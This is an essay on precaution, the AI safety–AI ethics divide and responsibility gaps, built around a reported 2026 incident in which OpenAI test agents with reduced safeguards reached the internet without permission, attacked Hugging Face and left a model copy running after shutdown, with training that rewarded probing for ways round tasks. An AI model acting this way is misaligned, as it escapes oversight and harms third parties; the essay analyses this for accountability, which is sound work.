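Advanced AI comes close to meeting the first condition, since informed people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from very low to almost certain. But someone who argues that a government should fund AI safety because the risk is 10 per cent cannot consistently argue that it should also use maximin because nobody knows the risk. The fourth condition is more disputed, because the attack on Hugging Face makes some loss of control realistic but is much weaker evidence that extinction is.

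The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with medicine roughly as it is now, but someone with a fatal illness has much to gain from faster progress and would find the "guaranteed minimum" unacceptable.

Extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be, but the third condition also requires that the cautious option not have an equally bad worst case. Humanity might give up advanced AI and later die out in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. In the table, if a year of tests could miss the fault and lead to a disastrous launch, the worst score in both rows would be −1,000 and maximin would not favor either option.

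The conditions for Gardiner's principle therefore fit a delay to look for dangers better than they fit a permanent ban. A ban would give up very large benefits and might leave people exposed to other disasters. A year of testing gives up much less, so even a patient who wants faster progress might accept it, unless they expect to die that year.

Other philosophers doubt that any single rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that people's judgements about precaution fit a collection of practices, like those of navigators, better than one formula. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* points out that someone may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, because she is averse to risk. Gardiner's first condition would then be unnecessary for her own decisions, but this would not show how much caution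 a government should impose on people who are less averse to risk.

### What each argument would require

The arguments support different policies, even when they start from the same danger.

| Argument | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute right against risk | A halt to AI development | It would also stop driving |
| Hansson's criterion | A fair system that benefits each person exposed | Developers may define the "system" too broadly |
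| Contractualism, judged beforehand | A risk that no one could reasonably reject, given the benefits to her | It may accept many deaths to spare one person a certain injury |
| Contractualism, judged afterwards | Compensation for victims where it is possible; otherwise, often a halt | It forbids much ordinary policy and gives little guidance on extinction |
| Democratic consent | A public decision before companies go further | No existing electorate includes everyone at risk |
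| Jonas's imperative | No gambling with humanity's existence, whatever the benefits | It is unclear how small a chance of extinction stops counting as a gamble |
| The Rio Declaration's wording, applied to AI | Affordable protective measures before the evidence is complete | Governments can dispute what is cost-effective |
| The strong precautionary principle | Research and evidence of safety from developers before they go ahead | Present tests may not be able to supply the evidence |
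| Gardiner's principle | The option with the least bad worst outcome | Some people care a great deal about the benefits they would lose |

Suppose a developer offered to pay every person on Earth $1,000 in advance for accepting a 1 per cent risk of extinction from its AI system. Hansson would ask whether the payment and the system's other benefits gave each person a fair share. A contractualist who judged each person's prospects beforehand would ask whether anyone could still reasonably refuse. Most people could, since $1,000 is far below the roughly $100,000 at which United States regulators value a 1 per cent risk of death. Häggström would require the public's agreement before the developer went ahead, while Jonas would reject the offer however large the payment.

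## How AI safety and AI ethics differ, and whether they compete

Häggström's complaint that AI companies never asked permission from the people they endanger would be valid even if no disaster followed, because it concerns consent and authority as well as harm. Such complaints are a main subject of AI ethics, the study of what is right, fair and legitimate in making and using AI. Some people see AI ethics and AI safety as rivals for money and attention, while others see them as a single subject that has split for no good reason.

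### Five differences

AI ethics and AI safety differ in which harms they study, how distant those harms are, which methods they use, where their researchers work and publish, and what those researchers think matters morally. People often say that ethics deals with present harms and safety with future ones, but that describes only one of these differences. The differences don't always coincide, so the same work can resemble ethics in one respect and safety in another.

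*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, especially biased automated decisions. The safety papers dealt most often with badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and flawed benchmarks, rather than catastrophic risks. Some risks appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, such as algorithms that manage workers, decisions that people cannot appeal, and companies that collect data without consent. Others, such as agents that collude with one another or improve themselves, appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

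How soon a harm might occur does not determine whether it belongs to AI safety or AI ethics. A cyberattack could happen today, while the decline of public debate, which ethics researchers study, may take decades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5 per cent, so the experts agreed only a little. Their near-term worries came from both fields.

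Ethics researchers often ask the people affected by a system to help design or judge it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found almost none of this in the safety papers. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, a method absent from the ethics papers. Both groups try to explain why a model produced a particular result, but ethics researchers mostly want someone to be accountable when a system fails, and safety researchers want to stop it from failing.

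Ethics researchers have had two large peer-reviewed conferences of their own since 2018. Safety researchers have no equivalent and publish much of their work on company websites, as preprints or on forums. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building a separate intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

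The moral difference is the hardest to measure. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice. This division is only a tendency. Some safety researchers are longtermists, but an engineer can work on emergency brakes without any view about future generations. Someone who cares about justice can also object to a small group risking everyone's lives.

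### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car while she is on holiday, drives it carefully and returns it with a full tank. She is slightly better off, but he has still wronged her because the car was not his to take. AI can be involved in similar wrongs:

- **Illegitimate power.** A mayor secretly lets a company's system allocate public housing, and it gives every flat to the family the council would have chosen. Nobody loses a home, but the mayor has taken a decision away from the council and its voters.
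- **Opaque decisions.** A bank's model refuses a man a loan that he could never have repaid. The bank may have spared him a ruinous debt, but it gives him no reasons that he could check or dispute.
- **Denial of redress.** A benefits office refuses to hear a woman's appeal. The original decision was correct, so a hearing would not have changed it, but she was entitled to one.

These wrongs often lead to harms. An office that hears no appeals will not discover its mistakes, and someone will eventually lose money they needed. If the system never made mistakes, the objection about harm would no longer apply, but the complaint about entitlement still would.

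As Harding and Kirk-Giannini formulate it, even the Safety Conception, the broadest of the three definitions of the field, covers only research that aims to prevent or reduce harms. A project to secure appeals against correct decisions would not qualify. It could be included if people have an interest in receiving reasons or governing themselves, and the bank and the mayor harm them by setting back that interest. The word "harm" can be used this way, but then nearly every wrong is a harm and safety becomes almost the same subject as ethics.

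It would also make risk assessment harder. An engineer can compare a broken arm with a broken leg, but it is unclear how severe an unheard appeal is when the appeal would have failed. The mayor also can't defend himself by showing that the system allocated the flats a little better than the council would have, because the complaint is that he had no authority to hand over the decision.

### When a company trains on artists' work

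Artists raise both kinds of complaint when companies use their pictures without asking. Suppose a company copies an illustrator's 500 published pictures, along with 100 million others, to train an image generator. Over the next year her income falls from £40,000 to £28,000 because her clients use the generator instead. That £12,000 loss is a harm in the ordinary sense.

It is harder to show that copying *her* pictures caused the loss. They made up 0.0005 per cent of the collection, and the generator would have been practically as good without them, so her clients would have left anyway. The company could say the same to every artist in the collection, although it could not have built the generator without their pictures taken together.

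A muralist whose pictures are in the same collection would lose no income, because her clients want paint on real walls. If the company needed permission, it still wronged her, just as it wronged the illustrator. A human rival, however, might study the illustrator's pictures in a gallery, learn her style and take the same £12,000 of work. Most people would call this fair competition, so the rival harms the illustrator without wronging her.

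The company will say that its generator learns much as the rival did, and that anyone may study a published picture. The artists can answer that they published their pictures for people to look at, not for a company to copy into a product that makes thousands of images an hour. This dispute is about whether the company wronged the artists, and the size of the illustrator's loss doesn't settle it. The muralist's lost licence fee counts as a harm only if the company owed it to her, and the company owed it only if she had a right to refuse. So we must decide whether the company wronged her before we can count the harm.

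The case can therefore be a harm, a wrong or both, and harms and wrongs need different remedies. If the generator refused to imitate living artists, the illustrator might get some clients back, but the company would still have copied her work. A fund that replaced lost income would pay her but not the muralist. A rule requiring consent would protect both women's right to refuse, but the illustrator could still lose her clients if enough other artists consented.

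Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar division in research on training data. Ethics papers examine the origins of data to hold companies accountable, including for their use of intellectual property. Safety papers focus more on how the data affects a model's abilities and what the model memorises.

### Lazar and Nelson's sociotechnical approach

In 2023, as the British government was putting £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety could not answer critical questions. They wrote that "[o]nly a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers" from advanced AI. Lazar's summary in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes this approach as treating a technical system's risks as part of the wider social systems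 it belongs to.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 benefit claims a month as possible fraud, and 900 of them are fraudulent. A technical team might try to raise the 900 to 950. A sociotechnical team would also find out what happens to the 100 people wrongly flagged. If the office has cut its staff and stops payments before anyone checks the claims, these people may go months without money. Hiring two more reviewers could protect them better than a year's work on the model.

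Safety engineers are familiar with this way of thinking, as Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out. It also appears in official documents. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes NIST's description of AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature", and notes that the founding paper of Britain's AI Safety Institute called for "sociotechnical infrastructure". This wording is weak evidence of how either body spends its time.

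Lazar and Nelson's "only" is too strong if it means that technical repairs achieve little on their own. When an agent finds a hole in its test environment, an engineer has to close it. Their point is more convincing for systems already in use, where what happens after a mistake depends on staffing, incentives and the law. But a sociotechnical approach can still address only harm. The extra reviewers prevent hardship, and we can see why that is good without a theory of entitlement. An approach that also covers the muralist's case has to treat consent as important in itself.

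Some safety researchers have accepted much of the argument. In November 2023 a workshop at Stanford brought them together with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), a joint programme whose authors include the safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds significant overlap in the outcomes people want. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are less sure that a new field has formed, because they find it unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice or how it differs from existing safety work.

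### The attack on the movement's ideas and money

Other critics doubt the motives and assumptions behind AI safety. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism (which favours using technology to enhance people), effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI. They also argue that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

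Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they hold that nobody can build a system for safety if its uses are undefined, and they want researchers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope. Their argument is close to Habli's point that engineers judge safety for a stated use, and it would hold even if the history of eugenics had nothing to do with AI.

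The linguist Emily Bender has focused on the harms that talk of catastrophe conceals. She and Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. In May 2026 Bender called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so at least some of the claims had substance. A company can still use a true warning to draw attention away from its energy use or its treatment of workers.

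The critics also object to the movement's funding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, told Reuters that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

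Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe the movement in more detail in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that these sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company and reads papers on the community's forums, then realises that the same community is influencing journalists and politicians. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund greatly increased the money available to the community. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

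The AI safety community's close ties affect how much weight to give to agreement within it. If 100 forecasters have all read the same three essays, their shared conclusion is weaker evidence than the same conclusion reached separately by 100 people. But close ties don't show that the community is wrong about AI, since cancer researchers also share training, prizes and funders. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their work cannot show whether that community is any less close-knit.

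Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres and Gebru, that people can share assumptions without sharing a creed. The TESCREAL label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will cost lives. Effective altruists can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also points out that longtermism would make climate change more urgent, since Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. On this view, Torres and the longtermists mainly disagree about the factual question of how likely AI is to kill everyone.

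Brennan is right that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, but goes too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". By Bostrom's figures, two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about delaying superintelligence for a year if only one of them counts future generations.

### Who publishes with whom

The strength of Roytburg and Miller's evidence for a real division depends on how they labelled people. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 102,329 conference papers to the 6,442 they studied. They then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper that matched "red teaming" once and "algorithmic bias" twice would score one third and count as mixed. They classified 2,874 papers as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as mixed.

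The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", so an ordinary study of biased hiring could look like both safety and ethics research, which exaggerates the overlap between the fields. The instructions to the language model tended to understate the overlap, because they put bias and accountability under ethics, and robustness and catastrophic risk under safety.

Roytburg and Miller label each author by her papers, but co-authors share papers. Two people who have written exactly the same two papers get the same label whatever those papers are about. Part of the 83.1 per cent figure for collaborations within a camp therefore results from the method. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with one whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes the match that comes from sharing papers, so the comparison doesn't correct for it.

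Their other measures show a smaller gap. They counted how many pairs of authors they could connect in five steps, where each step goes from one author to a co-author:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% |
| One safety and one ethics author | 16.9% |
| One safety and one ethics author, with labels shuffled | 21.5% |

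Safety and ethics authors are harder to connect with each other than chance would predict. But they are slightly easier to connect than two ethics authors, so some of the distance comes from how scattered ethics researchers are. At seven steps, the difference between same-camp and cross-camp pairs was no longer statistically significant. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps, compared with 52.9 per cent when the camp labels were shuffled. Most research communities probably rely on a few well-connected people to a similar degree.

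The study also omits journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears. Its evidence supports some social separation between safety and ethics researchers, but not complete separation. The content of their work may even be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers had grown more similar to the average ethics paper over the years, though they warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

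Roytburg and Miller think the division between AI safety and AI ethics weakens public policy, and say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. They cite the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as an example. That edition did cover bias, but their description fits the narrower 2026 edition.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of AI safety argue that it draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee gave policymakers a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds that neither stories of utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI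 may do to the global South.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. In each experiment, one group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

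Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the expected impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the expected impact rose by 0.11 points, well within the range of chance.

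People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is reasonable evidence that a few alarming articles do not make people forget about bias. But the participants answered soon after reading, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, they could rate every danger highly, while a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how institutions choose their agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

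Ethics can receive a smaller share of AI research funding and still receive more money. Suppose a ministry spends £20 million a year on AI research, half of it on ethics. Alarmed about extinction, it raises the total to £100 million and gives 15 per cent to ethics. The ethics budget has risen from £10 million to £15 million. To show that talk of extinction took money from ethics, researchers would have to estimate what the ministry would have spent on ethics without that talk.

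Critics say that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. They concede that the talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist and openly played down current harms.

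The evidence from actual decisions is mixed. The cuts to "trust and safety" teams that Lazar and Nelson noted fit the distraction claim, though companies also cut staff to save money. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work and kept loss of control. The tasks of its American counterpart included neither, so national security and commercial competition took priority over both camps' concerns there. The EU AI Act covers the concerns of both camps.

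### Proposals for joining the two

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the two camps look for what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, most people can support an inspection without first deciding how much future generations matter. The policies below are examples where this might work.

| Policy | A safety reason | An ethics reason | Where agreement may end |
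|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside auditors | They may find dangerous abilities | They may find discrimination | Which tests come first when time is short |
| Public reports of incidents | Engineers learn from near misses | Victims learn whom to complain to | How serious an incident must be |
| Disclosure of training data | Researchers can trace where an ability came from | Artists can find out that a company used their work | Whether to reveal dangerous material |

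In the dispute over the 2023 letter, the two sides wanted some of the same rules but still disagreed about which dangers the public should hear about. In its reply, DAIR (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but condemned the letter because, in its view, "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh has tried to connect the fears themselves. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly looks for ways in which existing AI could worsen other existential risks. For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a severe shock, such as a pandemic,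 and that a healthy society would fail to recover from one such shock in 100. If disinformation and surveillance destroyed so much trust that it would fail after one in ten, the yearly risk of permanent collapse would be:

- before: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent
- after: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent

A tenfold increase would give someone worried about extinction a strong reason to care about disinformation now. But nobody knows how far disinformation lowers the chance of recovery, and with enough steps almost any harm could appear to lead to catastrophe. This argument for caring about disinformation also would not help the muralist, and if it is the only one offered, present harms matter for the wrong reason. A woman turned down for a job by a biased system has a complaint whether or not her rejection weakens civilisation.

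Joint organisations could help reduce the social separation between the two groups. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds conferences for both, though Roytburg and Miller observe that even its calls for papers tend to put the topics in separate tracks. They recommend tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and tests that measure both kinds of failure together.

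Testing safety and fairness together could reveal a problem that separate tests would miss. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, but also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless questions in standard English and 6 per cent of those in Jamaican English. Its developers make the filter stricter, so that it blocks 99 dangerous requests, but wrongful refusals rise to 3 per cent for standard English and 12 per cent for Jamaican English. A safety team that looked only at the dangerous requests would report success. With both results, the developers can see that the change mostly affects Jamaican users, and can try to improve how the filter handles their English before making it stricter.

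Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend starting with shared problems, such as unreliable benchmarks and models that nobody can explain. They leave aside cases where one camp's remedy rules out the other's. For instance, publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study its biases without asking the company, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that open confrontation may be more useful than compromise in some of these cases, because a compromise can weaken the rules that both sides wanted.

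## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm

Responsibility for AI harms can be forward-looking or backward-looking. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm. Backward-looking responsibility concerns harm that has already happened, and can mean owing people an explanation, deserving blame or having to compensate the victim.

A company's duty to prevent harm is separate from its responsibility to answer for harm that occurs. Suppose a firm tests its delivery robots thoroughly, but one injures a pedestrian because of a chip fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The firm did its duty beforehand and doesn't deserve blame. It still owes the pedestrian an explanation, and it would be strange for its managers to treat the accident as no more their concern than anyone else's. Now suppose a rival sends robots with untested brakes down a busy street and, by luck,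 they hit nobody. The rival has neglected its duty to prevent harm, although it has no victim to answer to. A regulator who acted only on injuries would miss this firm until one of its robots hurt someone.

### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case for theories of responsibility because the published reports give dates. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out what they could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early alerts. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compiles a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. The table combines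 the three accounts.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody stopped the work |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | The staff on call judged that the test did not need to stop |
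| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had put an internal service out of action | They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Nothing yet about the attack on Hugging Face, which took place on these days | The tests continued |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July |
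| 23–29 July | On 29 July, staff found a last copy of the model still running | OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and inference on 25 July |

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board, although staff had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who could have kept the tests switched off.

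OpenAI also admits that it had not used its monitors of models' written reasoning on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate slightly overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI has since improved them with this attack in mind.

In August, the company wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that some of the early warnings "could" have led to an earlier response. In its blog post the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. With "should", the company admitted that somebody had a duty to act, not only that somebody was able to.

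OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". In November, Sam Altman called it a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), but he rejected the California attorney general's account that the company had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public. OpenAI therefore accepts that it owes an explanation and repairs, but disputes how much blame it deserves. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue but wanted the complete records of what the models had done, since a payment alone would not have given him an explanation.

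### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for harm of this kind. The classic argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot control or foresee everything it will do.
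3. When such a machine does harm that they could not control or foresee, they are therefore not to blame.
4. The machine is not a person and cannot be to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame, even though blame seems due.

Engineers write the rules for older machines, so a bad result usually means that an engineer wrote a bad rule or that somebody misused the machine. For a learning system, engineers choose the data and the rewards, and its behaviour emerges from training. Matthias thought society had to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not resolve.

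Someone can be responsible for a harm without having predicted it exactly, if they knew that sort of thing might happen. A man who leaves a toddler alone beside a swimming pool is to blame if she drowns, even though he could not predict whether or when she would fall in. OpenAI likewise did not have to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular, only that its agents might break out of the test. By July, its staff had seen them reach the internet without permission.

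California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta is suing OpenAI and has the benefit of hindsight. Breaking into another firm is quite a large step from leaving messages on an internal service. A sensible engineer might have expected nothing worse than another outage, but might also have wanted to find out why the agents were on the internet before restarting the test.

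Control comes in degrees too. Nobody at OpenAI could steer every agent, but people there chose the test, the safeguards and when to resume. Matthias's second premise can even count against a developer, because a company that knows it cannot predict a system has a reason to contain and monitor it more carefully. A post on the blog Practical Ethics makes a similar distinction about autonomous weapons. If commanders knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, they are responsible and there is no gap. A gap is most plausible when they didn't know the weapon could commit such crimes.

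Matthias's argument fits the July attack best at the training stage. OpenAI found afterwards that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for ways around a task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Engineers who do not know what they are rewarding have little control over the result. But researchers had been describing reward hacking for a decade, so OpenAI knew about the general danger even if it missed this instance.

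Part of the gap may remain despite these objections. Suppose 100 companies make the same small mistake, which deserves a reprimand. At one of them, the mistake leads to 1,000 deaths. That company was unlucky, but it behaved no worse than the other 99. If it deserves only a reprimand, the victims' families want to assign much more blame than anyone deserves.

### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only part of what people want after a disaster. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which have organisational as well as technical causes. The table applies them to the attack.

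| Gap | What is missing | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Small, since staff had warnings and the company resumed the tests |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain to those affected what happened and why | Partly closed, since OpenAI published extracts from the agents' reasoning, but it says only that training "may have" contributed |
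| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can demand and examine | Still wide, because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Wide before the attack, because those who saw the warnings did not stop the tests |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply public accountability mainly to public bodies, but citizens have much the same claim against a private company whose tests endanger them. OpenAI commissioned an outside review by METR and Redwood Research and, according to Fortune (2026), asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes every warning that came before the tests resumed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint also alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents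 in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27 to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the case.

Active responsibility is forward-looking, and it is the gap OpenAI has done most to repair. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This new default matters a great deal because on 27 June the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test rather than a reason to let it continue.

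Rules won't help if employees are afraid to use them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI later dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Other employees may keep quiet if they suspect the researchers were dismissed for speaking up, though the dismissals alone don't establish that this was the reason.

### Is there a gap at all, and would it matter?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts other philosophers' replies by whether they doubt that responsibility gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, doubts that the gaps exist. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, in which people demand reasons, express anger, apologise, correct one another and impose penalties. These practices have adapted to children, companies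 and governments, so they can adapt to AI.

Events in the weeks after the attack support his view. Once OpenAI had identified its agents, Hugging Face, senators and attorneys general knew whom to ask for an explanation. OpenAI also quarantined the model's weights. A quarantine protects people from a dangerous model without expressing blame, as when a farmer locks up an aggressive bull, even though it looks a little like a penalty.

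Tigard's reply works less well when applied to individuals. In its account, OpenAI refers to teams and leaders but does not say who resumed the tests or what they had read. Outsiders who know whom to address therefore still cannot tell which individuals to blame. Someone may still be responsible, even if the public does not know who.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Suppose a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients with equal claims to it. Whichever patient she chooses, she may feel guilty for years about the other. People cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by handing them to somebody else, or by making them and suffering for it. A machine could take over the choice and reduce the burden on people, but Danaher thinks we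 get this benefit only if we accept that nobody will then bear the usual responsibility for the outcome.

This argument is humane to the doctor, but managers could abuse it. If the hospital has one bed because its managers closed the other ten, they would find it convenient for a machine to choose between the patients. The argument also does little to excuse OpenAI, which faced no tragic choice on 7 July. It could have kept the tests switched off and accepted a delay.

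The word "responsibility" may cause some of the trouble. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, a 2022 article, argues that the word obscures how complex these situations are and that other moral terms would serve better. The July attack supports this to some extent, because a yes or no on whether OpenAI was "responsible" would leave out who knew, who could have stopped the tests and who owes an explanation, and those three questions have different answers.

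### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who contributed enough to deserve the blame. Complicated technology makes this worse because it is harder to reconstruct what happened and who was responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes.

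Suppose an accident happens only if four independent safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 10,000. A different team looks after each safeguard. If one team relaxes its own so that it fails half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000, which the team could defend as still very small. If all four teams do the same, each relying on the others, the risk becomes:

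0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 in 16

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The models were running with reduced safeguards, the reasoning monitors were not running, the test's isolation had flaws nobody had found, and early warnings did not reach the leaders of the security response. Other firms had weaknesses too. In an article from The Register reposted by SoylentNews (2026), the cloud company Modal attributed its part in the incident to a customer's mistake and said its own platform was sound.

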